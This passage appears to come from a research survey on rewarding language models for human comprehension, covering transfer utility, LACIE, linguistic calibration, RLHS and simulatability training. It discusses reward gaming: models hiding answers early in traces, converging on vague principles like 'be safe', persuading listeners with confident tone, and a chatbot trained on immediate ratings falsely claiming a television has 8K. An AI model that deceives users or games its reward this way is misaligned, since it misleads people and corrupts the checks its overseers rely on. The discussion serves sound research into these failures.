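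$$\mathrm{TU} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x \in \{2,4,\dots,100\}} \mu(x)$$

Suppose a weak model solves 20% of the problems at every point in the first half of the traces and 60% at every point in the second half. The transfer utility is then 0.40. A trace that makes the way forward clear early scores higher than one that skips the hard steps and then gives the result.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models working on problems from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (the entrance test for US law schools). The weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers scored only traces that led to a correct answer.

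The abstract says that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. The paper's own rankings are less tidy, as eight of the twelve models show:

| Model | Average accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
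| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

The abstract is right about GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranks first for transfer utility. Magistral-Small ranks last for transfer utility, though it is in the middle for accuracy.

The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but this is thin evidence that better models write less usable reasoning. The figure pools all 36 combinations of model and dataset, and much of it comes from differences between the datasets. The large models were more accurate on MATH than on GPQA, while the weak models did better with GPQA traces. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a weak model can get some of its questions right by guessing. Within each dataset, the correlation calculated from the published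 scores is about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for the LSAT, all too weak to mean much with 12 models.

Length is a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.68. On MATH, Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces averaged 2,164 tokens and GPT-OSS-120B's averaged 581. The ranking stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues used only the parts of the traces before the correct answer first appeared, so copying an answer that was stated early and then rechecked over many steps doesn't explain most of the result. A length penalty may well remove steps that a weaker reader needs.

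Roytburg and colleagues scored reasoning traces with three ordinary reward models, two trained on preferences and one trained to judge individual steps. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility (between −0.09 and +0.02 for individual traces). Training on these scores would therefore do little to encourage reasoning that a weaker model can use.

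### Using transfer as a reward

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) turned the same kind of test into a training reward. They cut each trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the opening to a smaller model, the receiver. The writer got 1 point if the receiver reached the correct answer, 0.1 if its own answer was correct, and a separate reward for proper formatting.

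A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 77.0% of a set of MATH problems right, compared with 76.2% for ordinary RLVR, so there was no sign of a legibility tax. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the figures to 84.2% and 82.2%. But a Llama model trained the same way got 45.0% right, compared with 50.0% for RLVR, although its most common answers were right more often than RLVR's.

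Late in ordinary RLVR training, the receiver succeeded less often with the writer's traces, although the writer's own accuracy held steady. This supports Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness alone can make solutions less useful to others.

The choice of receiver also mattered. The Qwen writer reached 77.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen receiver but only 74.0% with a Llama receiver twice that size, so the receiver's size can't explain the difference. Perhaps Qwen models continue each other's reasoning more easily because they phrase it in similar ways, in which case a writer could earn the reward with text that suits only related models. It could also earn the reward by stating the answer in the first 30% of every trace. To detect this, Roytburg and colleagues propose a second measure that is high only when the weak model's first successes are spread evenly along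 the traces.

### From small models to people

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Roytburg and colleagues ran a test with people. Kirchner and colleagues' tests with contractors provide the best evidence that training against a small model helps human readers, but they covered only school mathematics under a 45-second limit. Small models and people also miss different errors. The verifier gave a high score to a wrong solution from round 3 that claimed November has 11 days.

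In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared people and models more directly. They had 19 undergraduates and three language models judge answers to competition mathematics problems, with and without the accompanying explanations.

| Judges | Correct verdicts from the answer alone | Correct verdicts with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models answering at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
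| Models reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |

The large gain in the top row comes partly from the choice of problems, because Zhu and colleagues made sure that half were ones that models had misjudged without an explanation. The students' small loss could easily be due to chance, since it rests on about 150 judgements in each condition. The students could mostly work out the problems themselves, so the explanations had little to add. Agreement between individual students and models was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who rewarded a writer for helping these models would be relying on a gain that the students didn't show.

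Zhu and colleagues also used models as judges to test whether explanations expose wrong answers that had seemed right without one. For one model, Tulu3.1-8B, explanations exposed 71.7% of these errors before preference training and 60.2% after it. This drop is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that people accept more wrong answers after RLHF. Adding information from the model's other attempts at the same problem or from outside fact-checking helped the judges catch errors, but rewording the explanations did not. A translator may therefore need more information than the solver's text contains.

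Someone who can check a text may still not understand it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants read reasoning in several formats. With plain step-by-step text, they located a planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of correct traces. But across the formats, they did not consistently agree on which steps mattered or how the steps supported one another. They also liked another format more than plain text, so preference ratings would have favoured a format that was worse for checking. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found, by contrast, that people checked reasoning more accurately with interactive formats than with plain text, so the best format seems to depend on how well each one is designed.

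Roytburg and colleagues found a similar gap between using a trace and checking it. They planted errors in some traces and asked weak models to judge whether each whole trace was correct. In mathematics, traces from models with high transfer utility were also easier to check. On the LSAT, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on such traces but did not catch more of the errors. In graduate-level science, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a weak model can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know.

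A reader can also follow a text and still miss what it leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and models had more trouble detecting missing premises than contradictions or invented claims. The confident ramipril answer has such a gap, and a prover-verifier game might not correct it. If the answer key specified only that the patient should keep taking the tablet, the program would mark both ramipril answers as correct, and training would not teach the verifier to score the one with the advice about vomiting higher.

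The theory behind the game also assumes a checker who is more reliable than a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes even when told what to check. For example, a patient comparing the plain answer with the NHS guidance might look at the page for a different medicine.

Finally, users often don't read the reasoning that these methods improve. Kirchner and colleagues trained solutions addressed to the user, but transfer utility applies to reasoning traces, which many companies hide or replace with a summary. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate traces from DeepSeek-R1 or one of three alternatives. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces worked best for three of four smaller models, and Roytburg and colleagues rank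 them third for transfer utility. But when people rated whether they had understood the reasoning, these traces scored 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for short summaries of them. People also found the full traces much more demanding to read. These ratings measure perceived understanding rather than actual comprehension. A developer who wants clearer replies has to test the small model on the replies themselves.

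## Rewarding accurate beliefs and good decisions in the user

A chatbot can answer a question correctly in a test and still leave its user with the wrong answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how accurately two language models answered 396 questions on their own with how accurately people answered them using the models. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement. Participants could talk to the model however they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

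In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone, but significantly worse than GPT-4o by itself. When the researchers gave each model the full question, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was only 9 points between people who used the two models straight away, and 5 points between people who had first tried the question alone. A developer who tested only the models would have greatly overestimated how much more GPT-4o helped users than Llama did.

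Some of the loss happened before the model replied. Users' messages were more ambiguous than the prompts used to test the models alone, which contained the whole question and every answer option. But users sometimes caught a model's mistakes, and Llama made more of them. In mathematics, Llama's users did no worse than Llama alone.

Readers can also miss information that a reply contains. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice for the public, describes a reply that gave a dizzy user relevant medical facts but didn't ask for more information, the one thing the user needed to provide next, until the end. Many people are exposed to this problem. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

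A reward based on what users believe or decide after reading the reply could reflect both kinds of loss, which checking the reply for correctness would miss.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a reader accepts its answer. The model is right on 60 questions out of 100, and readers have no way to check. If more confident wording leads them to accept 20 more answers, about 12 of those will be right and 8 wrong, but the reward counts all 20, so the developer is rewarding persuasiveness.

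Acceptance of good and bad advice can rise together, as it did when physicians saw answers with citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time if it had no citation and 77% if it had one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but a reward for acceptance would have favoured the cited ones.

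*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) ranked answers by whether they were correct and whether a listener accepted them. The last column of the table gives the results of its test with people, before and after training.

| Answer | Listener | Reward for acceptance alone | LACIE's ranking | Number of answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 1 | Joint best | 31 → 30 |
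| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | Joint best | 10 → 24 |
| Correct | Rejects | 0 | Third | 6 → 7 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 1 | Worst | 32 → 17 |

To apply this ranking, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took 10,000 trivia questions and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write ten responses to each. The same model also played the listener and gave the probability that it would accept each response. They instructed the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but it did not do this reliably, so they used a program to blank out the answer in each response. The listener then judged mostly by tone, hedges and supporting detail. They counted a response as accepted if its probability was above 0.66, the median.

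This produced about 14,000 ranked pairs of answers to the same question. The researchers trained models directly on the pairs, without a reward model, to make the higher-ranked answers more likely. Training Mistral on correctness alone raised the simulated listener's AUC, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, from 0.54 to 0.58. Training with LACIE's ranking raised it to 0.74.

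In the human test, crowdworkers accepted or rejected answers to trivia questions, and the researchers left out any question whose answer a crowdworker already knew. People accepted 41% of wrong answers (17 of 41), down from 76% (32 of 42), and nearly as many correct answers as before. The drop was statistically significant, but only five people took part.

Some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer. In an automatic test, the trained Mistral model gave no answer to about 25% of questions, compared with under 1% before training. Declining is often right, but it is less clear that the wording of the remaining answers helped people learn anything. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered "December", with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A listener would be right to accept this answer but would learn only the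 month from it.

Like the prover-verifier game, LACIE can't correct a model for leaving out information that is also missing from the answer key. If the key left out the advice about vomiting, training would favour whichever ramipril answer the listener accepted, probably the confident one.

### Scoring a reader's forecast

Many decisions depend on how likely something is, and a yes-or-no verdict on an answer loses that information. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if any other statement scores worse. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is a penalty,

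$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability of "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no.

Suppose "yes" is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who states 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 when the answer is yes and 0.49 when it is no, for an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. The right-hand column of the table shows an alternative scheme in which the forecaster says "yes" with the stated probability and gets 1 point for being right.

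| Stated probability of "yes" | Average Brier penalty (lower is better) | Average points for being right (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A model that is 70% confident in an answer gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 70%, whereas a reward for being right encourages it to claim more certainty than it has. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that the usual right-or-wrong reward in RLVR will make a model overconfident.

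*SanSi* (2026) repairs this reward by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the answer it chose. If the model picks "yes" 90% of the time in the example above, saying "yes" earns $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$ on average and saying "no" earns $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. Training shifts probability towards "no" until the model picks "yes" 70% of the time, when both answers earn 0 on average. On average, these updates push the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score would. In each of three runs, the resulting model had a lower calibration error than one trained on labelled answers. Their accuracy was similar.

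These two papers concern the probabilities that a model assigns to its own choices. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead applied a proper scoring rule to the reader's forecasts. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Their training started with trivia questions. A language model turned each one into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about" the topic, and the model in training wrote the paragraph. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the true answer, which is another strictly proper rule. The reward is −0.22 if the reader assigns the true answer 80%, and −2.30 if the reader assigns it 10%.

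The writer first had to learn to express doubt. Band and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs for the same request, and another language model merged them into one that stated confidence in each answer based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% another, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as a slim possibility. They trained Llama to imitate these merged paragraphs, then used reinforcement learning with the reader's score.

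The simulated reader consisted of two small models, one that listed the possible answers in a paragraph and one that assigned each a probability. These probabilities did not have to add up to 1, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when they did not. Otherwise, the writing model could have raised its reward by making every possible answer sound certain.

Band and colleagues then tested the paragraphs on people, who had to ignore anything they already knew about the answer.

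| Training | Readers' accuracy | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitation of the merged paragraphs | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Imitation, then reward for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The figure of 0.404 is what we would expect if readers were always completely certain, since they were wrong 40.4% of the time. Paragraphs without hedges gave them no reason to be less certain. Imitation brought most of the improvement. The further fall to 0.116 suggests that the reward helped too, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. With simulated readers, a similar fall from 0.166 to 0.108 was well outside the margin of error.

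The benefit was smaller on biomedical questions, which did not appear in training. The simulated readers' calibration error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 when the model had learned from correct answers alone. Their confidence was still off by about 34 percentage points, which is a lot for someone deciding what to do about a medicine.

Calibrated forecasts matter because they let a person weigh the possible harms of each choice. Suppose ringing the doctor is 1 unit of trouble for a patient and ignoring a serious problem is 20. If the chance of a serious problem is 10%, staying at home means 2 units of trouble on average, so the patient should ring. But if an answer leaves the patient believing the chance is 2%, they will expect only 0.4 units from staying at home and won't ring.

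Showing people a model's uncertainty doesn't always improve their decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three ways of displaying it next to answers to difficult medical questions. Users got between 61.7% and 64.8% of the questions right with the displays and 65.7% without them, and the differences were not significant. The researchers suspect that the model's uncertainty estimates were overconfident, which would have misled users who followed them closely. The kind of training Band and colleagues propose might fix the estimates, but their experiment with people measured forecasts about trivia, not decisions.

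### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep ratings as the reward but collect them later. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), a simulated user talks to a chatbot, makes a decision and sees a simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

They tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot has a table of three products' prices and features. The user can't see the features and has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The user's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable television is $400 gets 0.8.

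The trouble with an immediate rating is that the user has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that prediction. Write $z$ for the conversation, $a$ for the user's choice and $s$ for the facts about the products. In simplified form, the ratings before and after the outcome estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,a)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,a)\big]$$

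Here $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation, and $P$ is what the simulator predicts without having seen it.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K, but the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does. A user who is 95% sure of this expects a utility of $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.90$ from buying it. An honest chatbot leads the user to buy nothing, for a utility of 0, so immediate ratings favour the false claim. Once the user learns that the television isn't 8K, the false claim has a utility of −1 and the honest reply is rated higher. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but the chatbot can't influence its errors to get a better rating.

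Llama-3.1-70B served as both the user and the simulator, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero, whereas training on simulated outcomes raised both. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

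| | Immediate ratings in training | Simulated outcomes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. On average, those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing, and their initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

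The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary RLHF, because the simulated user couldn't check any claim before rating it. Wen and colleagues' reward models likewise scored quotations from passages they weren't given. A rater who had looked at the product table first would also have caught the false claim about 8K. The benefit may therefore come more from learning the facts than from experiencing the consequences, though for many real decisions people can learn the facts only by experiencing the consequences.

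The simulator must also include the right consequences. This is easy in the shopping task, because the product table shows whether a television meets the requirement. For the ramipril patient, the two answers lead to different outcomes only if the simulated months include an illness. If only one simulated patient in 50 gets a stomach bug, the confident answer does no harm in the other 49 cases and may still be rated higher because it is warmer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with several stages would need a more adaptive simulation.

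A better simulated user could also help. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on their records of real conversations, it got better at estimating how often users would get each question right. On new questions, the correlation between its estimates and the real figures rose by more than 20 points.

### Predicting what the model will do

Besides beliefs about the world, users form beliefs about the model, such as whether it would mention a dangerous side effect if there were one. Researchers call an explanation simulatable if it helps someone predict how the model will behave on related inputs.

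*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduced a measure called normalized simulatability gain. It works like Hake's normalized gain, but compares a predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation instead of a reader's scores before and after reading.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to give explanations of this kind. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination. They separately gave it a request of that type. A jury of language models, each instructed to follow a different ethical framework, judged whether the response complied with the stated rule. The average verdict was the reward. Training could change the explanations to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the explanations, or both.

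Before training, Llama's explanations made Gemini, Google's model, worse at predicting which of 400 borderline requests Llama would refuse, with a gain of −0.09. After training on explanations, the gain was 0.81. In another test, Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its own explanation. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after.

Training on behaviour made the model safer but no easier to predict. The share of attempts to obtain harmful answers that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the simulatability gain also fell, to −0.29. With training on both, the gain was 0.66 and 3.5% of attempts succeeded.

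A model's behaviour can be simulatable without being good. Pres and colleagues point out that a model could truthfully report that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but anyone who read the explanation could predict when the model would refuse. Models can also easily exploit the reward by giving vague principles. In early versions, they often converged on "be safe", which fits almost any response and predicts very little. The researchers countered this with structured questions, extra rewards and the varied jury, since jurors with different ethical views should disagree about how to apply a vague rule.

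The predictor in these experiments was always a language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, though with ordinary explanations and no training. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", a model's answer, and a changed question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They had to predict the model's answer to the changed question, even if they thought that answer would be wrong.

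The explanations helped both people and language models predict the answers more accurately. The weaker language-model judge gained about 31 percentage points and the stronger one about 15, because the stronger judge could already predict many of the answers without them. The gain also depended on how the researchers had changed the question, so a developer could make explanations look more or less useful by choosing different test cases.

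How convincing people find a model's explanation may be a poor guide to its simulatability, which is how well it helps predict the model's behaviour. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which people found models' explanations of themselves very convincing, but this did not correlate with simulatability. It also warns that people may predict from their general knowledge of the subject and ignore the explanation. Hong and Roth partly address this by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation.

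### Deferring without understanding

A user can make good decisions by following an adviser who is usually right, without understanding why the advice is right. Such a user could do well in the human tests of all three training methods. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions that people could answer themselves, Band and colleagues told readers to set their own knowledge aside, and Liang and colleagues hid the products' features. High scores therefore show that people relied on the model to the right degree, but not that they could explain an answer or use it elsewhere.

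Knowing when to defer to a model is often enough. Someone choosing between three televisions needs to know that none of them has 8K, and gains little from learning how screens work. Deferring well is also difficult, because people greatly overestimate the accuracy of models' answers.

The difference between making a good decision and having accurate beliefs matters when the same person faces a new problem. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) asked people to repair faulty database queries, then tested whether they understood them. With a language model, participants got 23 of their 32 completed repairs right, but only 14 of 24 comprehension questions. With web search alone, they completed 5 of 16 tasks and got one right, but answered 3 of 4 comprehension questions correctly. Four answers are too few to compare understanding between the two conditions, but the language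 model results suggest that people can produce a working repair without being able to explain it.

Changing the case can distinguish users who understand an answer from those who merely defer to it. Suppose three patients have read an answer about ramipril, and each states the probability that they should take today's tablet as usual. The table gives invented probabilities, with the Brier penalty in brackets.

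| Case | Take the tablet as usual? | Follows the original instruction | Suspects every change | Understands the link with fluids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels well | Yes | 90% (0.01) | 90% (0.01) | 90% (0.01) |
| Has drunk almost nothing for two days | No, ring the doctor | 90% (0.81) | 10% (0.01) | 20% (0.04) |
| Has a sprained ankle | Yes | 90% (0.01) | 10% (0.81) | 90% (0.01) |
| Average penalty | | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

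All three get the same score on the case the patient originally asked about and differ only on the two new cases. This works only if the patients answer without going back to the assistant.

Band and colleagues' method could use such cases, because their reward needs only a question with a known answer and a reader's forecast. They used trivia questions whose answers the paragraph was meant to contain. If the questions were about changed cases instead, a paragraph that only told the patient to keep taking the tablet would get a lower reward than one that also explained when and why to stop.

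## Choosing the reader and keeping the content accurate

A nurse and a newly diagnosed patient need different things from an answer about ramipril. A developer who rewards comprehension therefore has to decide whose comprehension to measure, and that choice can change which of two answers scores higher.

### When explanations get in the way

Psychologists call this the expertise-reversal effect. Teaching methods that help beginners can stop helping people who know more, and may even hold them back. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains it through working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. Beginners have no stored knowledge to organise new material, so an explanation provides the structure. Knowledgeable readers already have that structure, and matching the explanation against it takes effort they could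 have spent learning something new.

In a 1998 experiment that Kalyuga reviews, Yeung and colleagues put definitions of difficult words either directly above the words or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words, by 0.30 standard deviations. University students understood it better with the glossary, by 0.53.

Whether added explanations help also depends on the type of question readers are asked. In a 1996 study, McNamara and colleagues added explanations to a science text. Readers who knew little about the subject did better with the additions on questions that required inference or problem-solving, but readers who knew more did better without them. Both groups did better with the additions on questions about what the text stated. McNamara and colleagues thought the knowledgeable readers had worked harder to fill the gaps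 in the sparse version, whereas Kalyuga suggests that the extra explanations had burdened these readers.

According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues combined 176 effects from 60 studies. Beginners learned about 0.51 standard deviations more when given more support, while knowledgeable students learned about 0.43 more when given less. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities. Most of this research concerns lessons, so the effect on someone reading a 50-word answer may well be smaller.

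### Plain summaries for different readers

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of ten research papers in three studies, each with about 200 crowdworkers. Each person read three summaries: one made of sentences from the paper, one in plainer language and one in the plainest language. The table compares the plainest summaries with those made of sentences from the papers, which averaged 483 words.

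| Who wrote the plainest version | Average length | Information kept | Gain in reading ease for newcomers (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A science writer | 359 words | 48% | +1.49 |
| GPT-3 | 259 words | 42% | +1.64 |
| GPT-3.5, told to explain every detail | 1,005 words | 98% | +0.36 |

People who had never heard of the topic found the plainest text much easier when it left out about half the information, but only slightly easier when it kept nearly everything and doubled the length. The people who knew most about a topic rated all the versions about equally easy. August and colleagues asked readers how confident they felt in their understanding but did not test what they had understood.

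They also warn that plain text leads knowledgeable readers to skip sections, especially the one on a study's limitations. The evidence is mixed. In the first study, the most knowledgeable readers opened 0.68 fewer of the five sections in the plainest version than in the original sentences, but this group accounted for only 26 of 597 readings. In the second, the difference was 0.90 sections among people who said they had written research papers on the topic. These people accounted for 54 of 573 readings, but some of them were probably not experts, because nobody made that claim in the first study, which used the same papers and more carefully vetted crowdworkers. In the third study, readers with moderate knowledge skipped more of the middle version. The limitations section accounted for 25% of all skipped sections, slightly more than the 20% expected if readers skipped all five equally.

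### Personalised medical summaries

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested readers' comprehension and also asked for their ratings. Fifty US adults without medical training completed the study. Each participant read material on six Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. For the first three, they read the plain-language summary by the review's author or editor. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the review's abstract, then read a new summary that a language model wrote from the abstract and the conversation.

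| | Expert's summary | Chat, then personalised summary |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score (out of 12) | 9.03 | 9.83 |
| Rating for explaining unfamiliar ideas (1–5) | 3.82 | 4.27 |
| Rating for feeling tailored to the reader (1–5) | 3.73 | 4.09 |
| Rating for seeming faithful to the research (1–5) | 4.05 | 4.28 |
| Average length of summary | 398 words | 285 words |

Comprehension rose by 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the chatbot and 13 scored lower. Ratings rose on all nine qualities that participants judged, but the people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the test. No correlation was larger than 0.08, though a study of 50 people could easily miss a link as weak as the one Guo and colleagues found.

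The improvement may not have come from personalisation. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice could have contributed, although scores did not rise steadily within either half of the study. The personalised summaries were also shorter, and participants had discussed the research for several turns before reading them. Including a group that chatted and then read an expert's summary would have shown how much the conversation alone contributed.

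In a separate comparison, Chan and colleagues gave five models information such as a reader's survey answers and used GPT-5.2, one of the five, to check the summaries for errors and bias. When GPT-5.2 had this information, its score for covering readers' questions rose from 0.43 to 0.56, but its score for restating the abstract faithfully fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and its score for the accuracy of added explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.51. The last score depends on whether five extracts from medical papers supported an explanation, so a low score can mean that the extracts didn't cover the point.

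When a small Qwen model received the survey answers as a first-person life story, GPT-5.2 judged that 6.5% of the Qwen model's summaries reinforced a bias about a protected group. It found no such cases in GPT-4o's summaries or its own. This check was unreliable because it matched the majority of medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries they reviewed. Participants in the comprehension test read none of the summaries from this comparison, so the benefit and the drawbacks were measured on different texts.

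One conversation from the comprehension test shows how a mostly correct statement can mislead. A participant asked about two medicines, acetylcysteine and carbocysteine, and the chatbot emphasised that doctors recommend the treatment for children older than two. When asked which children faced safety concerns, the participant chose those older than two, but the correct answer was those younger than two.

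It is also unclear how a model should work out who its reader is. Age, education and health literacy did not predict who gained from the chatbot. People who said they knew a topic well tended to score lower, possibly from overconfidence, though this result might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. August and colleagues sorted their readers by the same kind of self-report. *ExPerT* (2026) instead infers expertise from what users ask and how they type. The user's vocabulary is a simpler clue. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people completed more tasks when an assistant adapted its jargon to what they knew.

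### Simplicity and accuracy

In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three models write plain summaries of 115 medical trials. Two senior medical students rated how accurately each summary described the patients, the treatment, the comparison group, the outcomes and the results.

| Model | Reading level compared with the abstract | Accuracy (1–4) | Summaries with a false addition |
|---|---|---|---|
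| Alpaca | 0.6 grades harder | 3.53 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 grades easier | 3.33 | 31.3% |
| Llama-2 | 2.9 grades easier | 3.00 | 38.3% |

Joseph and colleagues see a clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Alpaca mostly copied sentences from the abstract, which kept its output accurate but did little to help patients. GPT-4 and Llama-2 simplified by the same amount, but GPT-4 was more accurate, so a better model can make fewer errors without simplifying less.

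Later results support this. August and colleagues found errors in 14 of 120 pieces of text by GPT-3 and none in those by GPT-3.5. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the most fluent systems in a competition to simplify biomedical abstracts were generally also highly factual. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), however, describes a persistent trade-off. Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as an error. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) found that unsupported additions were the most common error in simplified text, but one of its examples is a model spelling out "CTG" as cardiotocography, an addition that a lay reader may need.

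Omissions are harder to detect than false additions. The legibility tax arises because a model solves fewer problems, but a model that simplifies can have all the facts and still leave out one that matters. In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) asked 120 people to read summaries of US Supreme Court decisions, written either by legal professionals or by GPT-4 at a seventh-grade level. About 80% of GPT-4's readers correctly identified which side the court had favoured, compared with a little under 70% of the other readers, as implied by the overall figure of 74%. GPT-4's readers also rated its summaries as clearer.

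That question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The only other test question asked for the area of law, and 96% of readers got it right. Neither question asked why the court had ruled as it did. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that simple summaries lose nuance. Their summary of *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in US schools, left out the evidence about segregation's psychological effects, and a reader could have answered both questions correctly without knowing about it. The official synopsis that GPT-4 had worked from also omitted this evidence.

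When a test is narrow, deleting safety information from an answer can raise its score and earn a higher reward. Suppose 100 patients read the plain ramipril answer, and the test asks whether someone who feels well should take today's tablet. Eighty-five say yes, and 15 half-remember something about pausing and say no. The developer deletes the sentences about illness, and 98 of the next 100 patients say yes. If the test had asked about someone who had been vomiting since last night, perhaps 80 readers of the full answer would have said to ring the doctor, compared with 5 readers of the shortened one.

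### A reward that puts accuracy first

One way to prevent this is to make accuracy a condition of earning any reward for comprehension. The following formula is an illustration, not a method that anyone has tested:

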